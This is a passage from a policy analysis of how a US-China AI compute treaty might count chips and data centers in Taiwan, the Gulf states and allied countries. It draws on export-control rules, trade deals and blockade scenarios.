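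The gap in production is large, but its size depends on the measure. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity for processes more advanced than 7 nanometers is over 11 times the 7-nanometer capacity of Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. But much of TSMC's capacity goes to chips for phones and ordinary computers, while China's goes almost entirely to Huawei phones and AI chips. Rhodium Group calculates that China could make enough dies for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027 if a quarter of its 7-nanometer capacity went to them and yields were poor. With half the capacity and yields of 50%, the number would exceed 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips, which are considerably faster, in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and its output has been growing.

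China is constrained by memory and equipment as well as by dies. The United States bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the Chinese company CXMT had not yet shown that it could mass-produce a substitute. Chinese fabs also depend on foreign machines that need foreign parts and servicing. Counting only the fabs in each country would therefore overstate how fast China could rebuild and, as long as Taiwan kept shipping, understate how fast the United States could.

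New fabs can't close such a gap quickly. TSMC bought its Arizona land in 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Its second building at the site, finished in 2025, will need about two more years to reach volume production. This slowness would help a treaty, because inspectors would see a new fab years before it changed the balance. The parties could therefore declare their fabs and their sources of chips without adding either to the totals. A switch from phone processors to AI chips inside an existing fab would be harder to monitor.

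### Four places to put Taiwan's output

China would probably want Taiwan's fabs counted as American, and it could make a respectable case. American companies design the chips and buy most of them. According to Taipei Times (2026), a TSMC executive said the company's work had supported more than $350 billion of chip companies' revenue in 2025, mostly for American firms. American export rules also apply to the factories, and since 2020 they have progressively cut off Chinese designers' access to foreign fabs for the most capable AI chips.

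But Washington can use this power only to keep chips from China, not to force the factories to supply the United States. A January 2026 presidential proclamation (Federal Register, 2026) described the United States as "dependent on foreign sources" for semiconductors and treated that as a threat to national security. A government that imposes tariffs to bring production home can reasonably deny that the production is already its own. The argument based on American customers is weaker still, since their chips will be counted in the American total anyway once they are running. And if contributing to a chip were enough to claim it, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have claims too.

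The only basis for counting Taiwan's fabs as Chinese is Beijing's territorial claim. Beijing does not govern the island, tax TSMC or decide who gets its chips, and including the fabs in China's total would use up China's allowance on hardware that American rules largely keep from it. Yet if Taiwan is Chinese territory, as Beijing maintains, the territorial rule described earlier would count the island's fabs and data centers as Chinese. Beijing would want its sovereignty over Taiwan recognized without having these facilities added to its total. Washington might like to see them added but could not accept the implication that Taiwan belongs to China.

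Leaving the fabs out of both the US and Chinese totals avoids the double count and reflects the fact that neither country controls them. It is the best rule for a treaty about installed compute. Its weakness is that the two countries may have equal stocks of compute but very unequal supplies of new chips.

A separate limit on production would address that weakness. It could cap what Taiwan's fabs make, but that would need the consent of TSMC and the government in Taipei, neither of which would be a party to the agreement. Alternatively, it could cap what each party receives from all fabs, at say 2 million H100-equivalents a year, which would make Washington and Beijing responsible for compliance. TSMC could still sell to everyone else, but American or Chinese companies could then install chips beyond the limit in third countries, so the limit would also have to cover their foreign sites.

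The parties would also have to choose which stage of production to measure. Wafers are a bad unit because the same production lines also make phone chips. Packaged chips are better, and high-bandwidth memory might be better still, because AI chips need it and three companies make nearly all of it. Most of that memory comes from South Korean companies, so counting it would also keep Taiwan out of the agreement's text. The count would become less accurate if CXMT's memory succeeded or if designers found ways to use less memory.

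### Writing a treaty without naming Taiwan

Any entry for Taiwan first raises the question of whether it is a state. That question did not arise with British and French missiles, where the issue was whose side two recognized states were on. China claims Taiwan and threatens force to assert that claim. The United States does not recognize Taiwan as a country, though it is the island's strongest backer and main arms supplier. Beijing would not accept Taiwan's inclusion in a list of "third countries". Listing it under China would amount to an American concession on sovereignty, and Taipei would read it as one.

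The US already deals with Taiwan without settling Taiwan's status. The two governments signed their 2026 trade agreements through the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which act as unofficial embassies. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* refers to "the Taiwan side" and to benefits for "both territories". Global Trade Alert's *US Administration's commitments under the U.S.-Chinese Taipei Agreement on Trade & Investment* (2026) lists the January deal under "Chinese Taipei". The World Trade Organization, to which both China and Taiwan belong, also uses that name for Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", a term that describes who collects tariffs without taking a position on sovereignty.

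A compute treaty could borrow the customs formula, but it might not need to name Taiwan at all. It could require each party to count the chips its companies own or use, wherever they were made. If the treaty had to mention the fabs, an annex could list them by operator and coordinates, with a statement that the list doesn't affect either party's position on any territory. TSMC could also separately promise to supply production records, much as West Germany announced outside the INF Treaty that it would give up its Pershing 1A missiles.

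Inspections would raise the question of Taiwan's status again. In practice, inspectors would need permission from the government in Taipei to enter a fab in Hsinchu. Chinese officials who applied for it would be treating that government as the authority there, and it would be very unlikely to admit them as if they were visiting a Chinese province. Shipping records, or an outside firm that both parties trusted, would be easier to arrange than visits but would provide less certainty.

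### The 2026 trade deal and the pressure to move

The United States has been trying to get more of this production onto its own soil. Under a memorandum signed on January 15, 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI capacity, and Taiwan is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit, according to the Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. In return the United States capped its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and promised special treatment under Section 232, the law that allows tariffs on national security grounds.

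That treatment takes the form of a quota. While a Taiwanese company builds American fabs, it may import 2.5 times their planned capacity free of Section 232 duties. After it finishes them, it may import 1.5 times their capacity. For new fabs that can make 100,000 chips a year, this gives:

during construction: 0 made in America + 250,000 imported = 250,000

after completion: 100,000 made in America + 150,000 imported = 250,000

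The duty-free supply stays the same while the American-made share rises from zero to 40%, which is also Lutnick's first target. The quotas show that Washington is prepared to track Taiwanese chip imports against American capacity, and a limit on deliveries would require similar tracking.

For now the quotas have little effect on AI. The 25% duty that took effect in January covers a narrow range of advanced chips and exempts those for American data centers. As a result, the United States imported $143.2 billion of processing units from around the world almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). The government was due to review the exemption by July 1 but had published nothing by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

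The rest of the deal is less settled. NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* reported that a broader trade agreement, signed on February 12, had not entered into force by late May. On February 20 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, including the 15% rate. Taiwanese officials said the chip preferences would survive because they rest on a different law, according to Focus Taiwan. 應 (2026) reported in *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅* that in late November Taipei was awaiting the result of another American tariff investigation and expected the 15% rate to hold, while an opposition legislator asked whether chip duties might rise.

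TSMC has increased its spending regardless, adding $100 billion to its American plans in July for a total of $265 billion and 12 facilities. The Commerce Department's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits this to the January deal. Trump put the total at $365 billion in December, but TSMC told Reuters it was still $265 billion.

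Moving a fab from Taiwan to Arizona would not change a count of installed chips, because a chip in a Texas data center counts the same wherever it was made. It could change a count of production. The fab's output would count as American if production were assigned by territory or by which government could seize the fab, but it would stay Taiwanese if production were assigned by owner. The move would matter to China even under a treaty that ignores fabs, because it would give the United States a supply of chips that a blockade of Taiwan could not stop.

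How far this will go is uncertain, partly because the targets use different denominators. In January Lutnick spoke of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and in December he spoke of the country making 40% of the advanced chips it uses. If Americans use 60% of Taiwan's output, the second target equals only 24% of that output. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, expected less than 15% of TSMC's advanced production to be in the United States by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, according to Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026). He said this before the July announcement, but few of the fabs it added could be running by then.

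### What Taiwan wants

Taiwan's government welcomes its chipmakers' investment abroad but refuses to move the industry. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had threatened higher tariffs if Taiwan did not shift 40% of its chip capacity to the United States. *Taiwan Rejects Shifting 40% of Chip Capacity to US* reports that Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun ruled out relocating the island's science parks and said capacity in Taiwan would far exceed what its companies built in the United States or any other country. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reports that in July the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said TSMC had announced 16 fabs and packaging plants for Taiwan and that the United States would not match that number. TSMC's Arizona fabs may therefore add to the world's chip supply without reducing Taiwan's capacity much.

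One reason for the refusal is what Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan rejects possibility of transferring 40% of the island's semiconductor capacity* calls the "silicon shield", the idea that other countries will help protect Taiwan as long as they need its fabs. A compute treaty could weaken that shield even if it didn't mention Taiwan. Once the United States reached its limit, it would need only enough new chips to replace old ones, so TSMC's largest group of customers would buy less. A cap on production would hurt Taiwan more directly, reducing its income for the sake of an agreement between other governments.

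Taipei also has a political reason to object to being counted. If the fabs counted toward the American total, Washington would be bargaining with Beijing over Taiwanese property, and it refused to bargain over British and French missiles. Taiwan is not neutral between the parties, however. President Lai Ching-te has said that it is building a "non-red" supply chain, one without Chinese suppliers. Taipei also has some leverage, because TSMC's planning abroad involves getting its approval. Focus Taiwan reported that Taipei had cleared the company's new production plan for Japan.

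### A blockade or a seizure

Two treaties could respond very differently if China cut off Taiwan, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose Taiwan supplies the United States with 3 million H100-equivalents a year, fabs on American soil make 500,000 and Chinese fabs make 1.5 million. One treaty ignores fabs and lets each side install 10 million. The other counts a year of production toward each side's total, including Taiwan's on the American side, and sets both totals at 13.5 million. Under the second treaty, the United States has 10 million installed and 3.5 million counted from production, while China has 12 million installed and 1.5 million counted from production. China's extra 2 million installed chips compensate it for the American side's larger production.

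| Totals in millions | Fabs ignored (US / China) | Fabs credited (US / China) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 10 / 10 | 13.5 / 13.5 |
| Blockade stops Taiwan's exports | 10 / 10 | 10.5 / 13.5 |
| China seizes the fabs in working order | 10 / 10 | 10.5 / 16.5 |

Under the treaty that ignores fabs, the blockade doesn't show up at first, but chips wear out and become obsolete. If each side retires 2 million a year, after two years of blockade the United States would have 10 − 4 + 1 = 7 million and China would have 10 − 4 + 3 = 9 million, so parity would be lost without either side breaking a limit.

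The treaty that credits fabs makes a blockade more attractive, despite its apparent advantage of showing the loss on the first day. China would keep the 2 million extra chips it received to offset Taiwan's fabs, even after it had stopped those fabs from supplying the United States. A reopener would help little, since the United States could not use a right to install 3 million more chips if there were none to buy.

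The figure of 16.5 million for a seizure is probably far too high. The fabs would need replacement parts, servicing and materials from the United States, Japan and Europe, whose governments would presumably cut them off. Rhodium Group expects that tools in China's existing fabs would degrade and eventually fail without foreign servicing, and the same would happen to captured tools in Taiwan. China would also lose a supplier, because foreign fabs still make phone and car chips for Chinese companies.

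A better safeguard might be a clause that stops both sides from installing new chips whenever shipments from a listed group of fabs fall below a set level. In the example, both stocks would drop to 6 million after two years, so parity would hold. The clause might discourage a partial or deniable blockade, such as customs inspections that delay every ship, but a government prepared to invade Taiwan would be unlikely to respect it.

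## Gulf data centers with American chips

Some of the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan end up in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both countries have the land, energy and capital for very large data centers, but they need American chips and therefore American export approval. The largest Emirati project is Stargate UAE, which the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In Saudi Arabia the main builder is Humain, owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The host country usually controls the land and buildings, while American companies supply the chips and often run the software. A treaty could therefore plausibly credit these sites to the United States or to neither party.

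### Plans, deliveries and a war

President Trump and the Emirati president announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with Stargate UAE as its first gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

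An article on the law and policy site Just Security, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, estimates that the campus could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, which works out at 2 kilowatts per chip. Two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, equate the closely related GB200 with about 2.5 H100s (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*). On those figures the full campus would have

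2.5 million × 2.5 = 6.25 million H100-equivalents

If the United States had 10 million and China 2 million, as in an earlier example, crediting the campus to the United States would raise the ratio from 5:1 to about 8:1.

Little of this capacity exists yet:

| Project | Planned size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Rest of the UAE campus | 4 gigawatts | Planned, probably at several sites |
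| Humain with Nvidia | Up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 chips | First phase due to start in late 2026, large deployments from mid-2027 |
| Humain with xAI | 500 megawatts | Announced in November 2025 |
| Humain with AMD | Part of a larger program | First systems running since August 2026 |

On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts as expected, not running. The AMD systems are the clearest case of working Saudi capacity. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that they already serve customers inside and outside the kingdom. Humain's larger plans depend on money it is still raising. Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026) reports that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and may struggle to find enough customers.

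The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, has changed the Emirati plans. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces then released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reported that officials expected to spread most of the campus across the country and were considering underground halls and air defenses. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

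If the chips damaged in such an attack counted toward the American total under a treaty, the United States could install replacements in Texas without exceeding its limit. If they counted for neither party, American companies would lose capacity they had been using and might have no room under the limit to replace it at home.

### Who gets the chips, and on what terms

Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get 100,000, and American companies operating in the country, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would get the other 400,000. These figures come from press reports collected in *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

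Actual approvals started smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, about a third of Stargate UAE's first stage.

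In July 2026 Washington stopped requiring licenses for the main buyers of American chips in the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) exempts Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It does not set an annual number of chips. Other buyers in the UAE still need a license, and so does Humain, because Saudi Arabia received no such exemption.

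The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless they "become U.S. companies" by then or obtain a new approval. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors.

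In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers. It has since reaffirmed a promise to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

The most detailed public security terms apply to an older and narrower deal. Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in 2024, and the two companies signed a binding agreement on how G42 could use Microsoft's technology. According to Chavez, G42 must check who its customers are and exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee reviews compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese technology companies, though the agreement did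 not require this. The terms appear to cover only systems that Microsoft operates.

Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement in October 2025. Chavez expected its export licenses to ban Chinese equipment and staff, and to require activity logs, audits and access for American inspectors. The July rule contains no such terms. G42 may still be bound by some of them under its earlier licenses, but the US government has less opportunity to add conditions now that new shipments need no license. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had recommended regular reports to Washington on where the chips are. Treaty inspectors would need the same information, and could get it much more easily if the host had already agreed to collect it.

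### One site under five rules

G42 reportedly owns and pays for the Stargate UAE campus. Chavez expected American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, to run the AI models, software and cloud services there. The five rules for counting compute would assign the site as follows:

| Counting rule | Fact that decides it | Where the chips count |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The site is in Abu Dhabi | Neither party |
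| Owner | G42 owns the campus, but American companies may own some of the chips | Neither for G42's chips; United States for American companies' chips |
| User | American companies run the models, partly for Emirati customers | United States if the model company is the user; neither if its customer is |
| Power to switch off or seize | American operators can shut down the software; Abu Dhabi can cut the power or take the hardware | United States, if orders to the operators are enough; neither, if seizure is the test |
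| Bloc | The UAE is an American defense partner without a treaty of alliance | Depends on the list |

The reported import quota of 500,000 chips a year equals 1.25 million H100-equivalents, at 2.5 H100s per chip. A territorial rule would add none of them to the American total. An owner rule would add 1 million if American companies bought their 400,000 chips outright. But Just Security raised the possibility that G42 would own the whole cluster and give American companies the exclusive right to rent their share. The owner rule would then add nothing, even though the machines and their users would be the same. A bloc rule that included the UAE would add all 1.25 million.

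The owner rule could also produce a different result after April 2027. If G42 became an American company, its chips would count toward the American total without being moved. But selling some shares to Americans might satisfy the Commerce Department while leaving G42 under the control of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A treaty that classified companies by their ultimate owner would then count G42 as Emirati, even though American export rules treated it as American. The same would apply to Humain if it sold only a minority of its shares.

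Saudi sites are also hard to classify as a group. Amazon will operate the cloud systems in a planned "AI Zone" that it is funding jointly with Humain, but Humain will operate its Nvidia data centers itself. Of the 84 megawatts that Humain announced in October, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A rule that assigns computing capacity to the user's country would credit about 60% of that project to the United States. Nebius will be the first customer at Humain's planned Neom campus, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius is an Amsterdam-based cloud company that rents capacity to others, so inspectors would have to ask it who its customers were.

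Negotiators writing a bloc rule might borrow a list of countries from American export law. The July rule moved the UAE into a group that includes NATO members and other close allies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, and that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is in the group. A treaty that used this list would count Emirati data centers as American and Saudi ones as neutral, although similar American companies supply both.

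### What each side can withhold

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat to refuse future export licenses the strongest American tool, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. But a cutoff would work slowly. If a site had 400,000 chips of evenly spread ages and each lasted four years, it would still have 300,000 one year after a complete cutoff and 200,000 after two. The threat therefore matters more to a government planning its next expansion than to one that has already decided to break with Washington.

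American companies could act faster. OpenAI could withdraw its models, cloud operators could lock accounts, and Nvidia could stop supplying spare parts and software updates. It is uncertain how long a large cluster would keep working without that help, but it probably depends on how many local engineers know the system. Chavez calls the arrangement hybrid sovereignty, meaning that Gulf governments own the infrastructure but American companies control its most important components. He warns that without lasting American leverage, the projects could end up technically American but strategically unaligned.

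Washington has loosened its control somewhat. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July rule ended debate within the administration over supplying companies like G42. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that technology could reach China. The Commerce Department can still amend its list of approved buyers, and it could use the April 2027 deadline to make demands of G42. Some members of Congress also want to attach chip controls to the annual defense bill.

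The host country can cut the power immediately. Just Security also lists freezing payments, turning to Chinese suppliers and seizing the chips. These options could become more attractive as the project grows, because a government that had already deployed hundreds of thousands of chips would have more to seize and need the next shipment less. Emirati investments in the United States, worth more than $1 trillion by the Commerce Department's figures, give Washington leverage in return, since it could presumably freeze them.

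A host government that seized data centers could not immediately use their chips as one large AI cluster. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that nationalizing data centers and pooling their chips would not be straightforward, and that dividing the chips among several companies lowers the risk. Spreading the campus across the country would probably lower it further, because chips that train one model together need very fast connections. The Emirati government is considering this change to protect the campus from missiles, but American officials worried about seizure also have reason to welcome it. The change would, however, give treaty inspectors more sites to visit.

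### If a host changes sides

Just Security's article described the Gulf countries in 2025 as swing states, with deep economic ties to both China and the United States. Switching to Chinese hardware looked difficult at the time, since the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips. China's chip output has grown since, so an Emirati threat to buy Chinese chips may be more credible in a few years if Chinese companies don't need them all.

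The Iran war has so far brought the UAE closer to the United States. The July rule cites Emirati help during the American campaign as a reason for the better treatment. But Iran attacked Gulf states because they host American forces, and a future Emirati government could decide that American-linked data centers make missile attacks more likely.

Suppose a treaty limits the United States and China to 10 million H100-equivalents each, both are at the limit, and 1 million of the American total is in the UAE. If the UAE seized those chips and rented them to Chinese companies, American companies would have 9 million left and Chinese companies could use 11 million. If the treaty counted chips by owner, China would still be at 10 million, because the seized chips would now be Emirati. If it counted them by user, China would immediately be over its limit and would have to end the rental or remove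 1 million H100-equivalents elsewhere. Under either rule, the United States could replace the lost chips, but only as fast as it could get new ones.

A compute treaty could avoid the CFE treaty's problem with states that changed sides. If a host seized a party's chips, the treaty could suspend the count for that host and give the parties some months to agree on new limits. Any Chinese gain from the seized chips would also shrink every year, because Chinese users could not expect American replacements.

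### Why a Pershing-style declaration would be harder

In 1987, West Germany had Pershing 1A missiles that carried American warheads, and it promised to dismantle them in a pledge separate from the INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United Arab Emirates could make a similar declaration about its data centers, which use American chips. It might cap the capacity that American and Chinese companies could use there and publish a yearly inventory. A US-China treaty would then bind only those two countries, and Washington would not have to negotiate limits on Emirati property.

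The comparison is weakest on control. West Germany could not have used its missiles after a quarrel with Washington, but G42's chips are already in Emirati buildings, and the UAE might run them for years after the Americans left. The missiles West Germany gave up were also obsolete, whereas the campus is central to the UAE's plan to make its economy less dependent on oil. And a missile only has to be dismantled once, while a cap on a working data center would need checking for as long as the treaty lasted.

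### Three cases for three columns

Beijing would probably argue that the Gulf sites are American in everything but location. American companies supply the chips and run much of the software, and American conditions keep Chinese companies out. American officials have made part of this argument by promoting Stargate UAE as a way to keep Gulf AI infrastructure under American rather than Chinese influence. In 2025 one unnamed official suggested that the world's most powerful training site in 2029 might be in the UAE. If a treaty capped only the compute on American soil, Chinese negotiators could fairly question how much it limited American AI capacity.

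But China buys a lot of Gulf oil and reacted with restraint in public to the 2025 deals. If it insisted that the sites were American, it would be placing two important trading partners in its rival's camp. A rule that assigns capacity by user would give China most of what it wanted without offending them, since capacity rented by American companies would count as American and the rest would not.

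Washington's best argument for excluding the sites is that it cannot guarantee access to them. They are on foreign soil, G42 answers to the Emirati national security adviser, and Saudi officials describe Humain's Nvidia chips as a sovereign asset for training national models. This argument is strong for chips that G42 and Humain own and use, but weak for the 400,000 chips a year intended for American companies, which Washington wanted in American hands because it trusted those companies more. A Chinese negotiator could also cite the demand that G42 become an American company as a reason to count the sites.

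The Gulf governments would have good reason to ask to be counted separately from the United States. Humain wants to process 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export. If their data centers counted as American, each chip in Abu Dhabi would take up part of an allowance that Washington might prefer to use for a chip in Texas. But the UAE gets its chips so easily because of its close relationship with the United States. Its ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, welcomed the new export status as confirmation of decades of cooperation, according to Aletihad's *UAE welcomes US decision to ease export controls* (2026).

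Even with a separate column, the treaty would constrain the Gulf companies. If rented compute counted toward the customer's country, G42 could use as many chips as it liked for Emirati purposes, but its American and Chinese customers would have to fit the compute they rented within their own countries' limits. The United States and China are the two largest markets for the services G42 hopes to export.

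## Allied clouds and the American rule that tried to count them

Most European countries, Japan, South Korea and Canada are formal American allies, and the Gulf states are not, so a count by bloc would add the allies' compute to the American total first. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that listed trusted countries and limited how much AI processing power countries and companies could hold, depending on where the chips were and who owned them. The government never enforced it, but the rule still shows in detail how compute might be counted across borders.

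### Who has compute in allied countries

An AI data center in an allied country may belong to an American cloud company, a local company or a public body. American companies probably own the most, since they operated 48% of data center projects outside the United States by value in the survey described earlier. Local cloud companies, such as Nebius in Amsterdam, buy the same Nvidia chips and rent them out. Public bodies mainly fund research supercomputers. Germany's JUPITER, one of the largest in Europe, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

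These numbers are small by American standards. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 newer and faster chips in December 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). They put the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at less than 5% in 2025, against about 75% for the United States. All the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appeared to have less computing power than a single site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large AI cluster publicly known to be running.

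The announced plans are much bigger. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that European AI data centers will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37% of that in France. Developers have announced projects of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt in South Korea, projects of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts in Canada, and sites of several hundred megawatts in Japan and Australia. Some of these will be finished late or never built. The European Union has promised up to five publicly supported "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each, and had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025. A year later, construction had not begun on any of the gigafactories. All five would hold about 500,000 chips, the number the United Arab Emirates was reportedly going to import every year.

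How much allied compute matters depends on the ratio a treaty sets. Europe 2031 forecasts that in 2031 the United States will have just under 70% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and Europe a little over 5%. Adding Europe to the American total would raise the US-China ratio only from about 4.6:1 to 4.9:1. But if a treaty required parity and limited each side to 56 gigawatts, China's forecast total, counting Europe's 21 gigawatts as American would use up more than a third of the US allowance.

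The choice of unit could make the problem worse. China has about 11% of the world's AI compute today when measured by electricity use, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips do less work per watt. Europe's share is roughly the same as that lower figure. A treaty that set parity at China's present level in H100-equivalents and counted all European compute as American would leave almost no room for data centers in the United States itself. The Soviet proposal of the early 1980s would have had a similar effect, leaving the United States 45 of NATO's 300 weapons. The comparison with Europe is rough, however, because the forecast counts European compute by location but takes China's share from a database of chip owners.

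### Three tiers of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Framework, appeared a week before President Joe Biden left office. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. The Framework required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country in the world, then made exceptions according to the buyer's tier:

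| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No cap, but buyers had to certify how they would use the chips |
| 2 | All others, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Capped by country or by company |
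| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Licenses normally refused |

Tier 1 resembled a list of American allies, but it left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and the Baltic states, and included neutral Ireland. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, infers that the United States wanted partners whose export controls were as strict as its own. Negotiators writing a bloc rule would also have to choose whether to go by alliances. They could count Polish data centers as American because Poland is in NATO, or as neutral because the United States had not trusted Poland with unlimited chips.

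### The unit and the country caps

The Framework measured chips by "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these combined operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which was enough to bring it under the strictest controls. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A data center's total was the sum of its chips' TPP. Like a count in H100-equivalents, this total leaves out memory and the connections between chips.

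Each Tier 2 country could have up to 790 million TPP installed by the end of 2027, which CSIS converts to 49,901 H100s. The cap could double if the country's government gave Washington security assurances. Chips that broke down or left the country no longer counted toward the cap. Because the cap was a fixed amount of TPP, it would have allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s equal about 13,000 GB300s, an Nvidia model new in 2025.

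A company could escape the country cap by getting approval as a "validated end user", which required strict security and a review by several American agencies. An approved company from a Tier 2 country could hold about 320,000 H100-equivalents in each country by 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that approved companies' chips did not count toward the country's cap. With three such companies at their limits, a country with a cap of 50,000 could have had

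3 × 320,000 + 50,000 = 1,010,000 H100-equivalents

The country cap was therefore, in effect, a limit on buyers the US government had not vetted. For vetted buyers, who owned the chips mattered more than where they were. The chips' owner had to apply for approval even if another company owned the building, and a third company operating the chips needed approval too.

### One company's limits

Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could apply for a broader approval that covered data centers almost anywhere. In return they had to accept limits on where they put their chips, set as shares of everything that they, their parent companies and their subsidiaries owned. An American cloud company with 4 million H100-equivalents would have had these limits:

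| Where the chips are | Share of the company's total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 2 million |
| All Tier 2 countries together | At most 25% | At most 1 million |
| Any one Tier 2 country | At most 7% | At most 280,000 |
| Tier 3 countries | None | None |

The 18 partners had no limit of their own. The company could put up to 2 million H100-equivalents in them, minus whatever it had in Tier 2. To use its full Tier 2 allowance, it would have needed sites in at least four Tier 2 countries, since three could hold only 840,000.

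The limits rose with the company's total, at least half of which had to be in the United States. To place 350,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, it had to own 5 million altogether, with at least 2.5 million of them in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the purpose as letting trusted companies expand quickly while "keeping frontier training at home".

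A French company of the same size would have had to keep 3 million H100-equivalents in Tier 1, but none of them had to be in France or the United States. An American company's chips in allied countries such as Germany or Japan were treated the same as chips in Texas under the 25% limit, but as foreign under the 50% limit.

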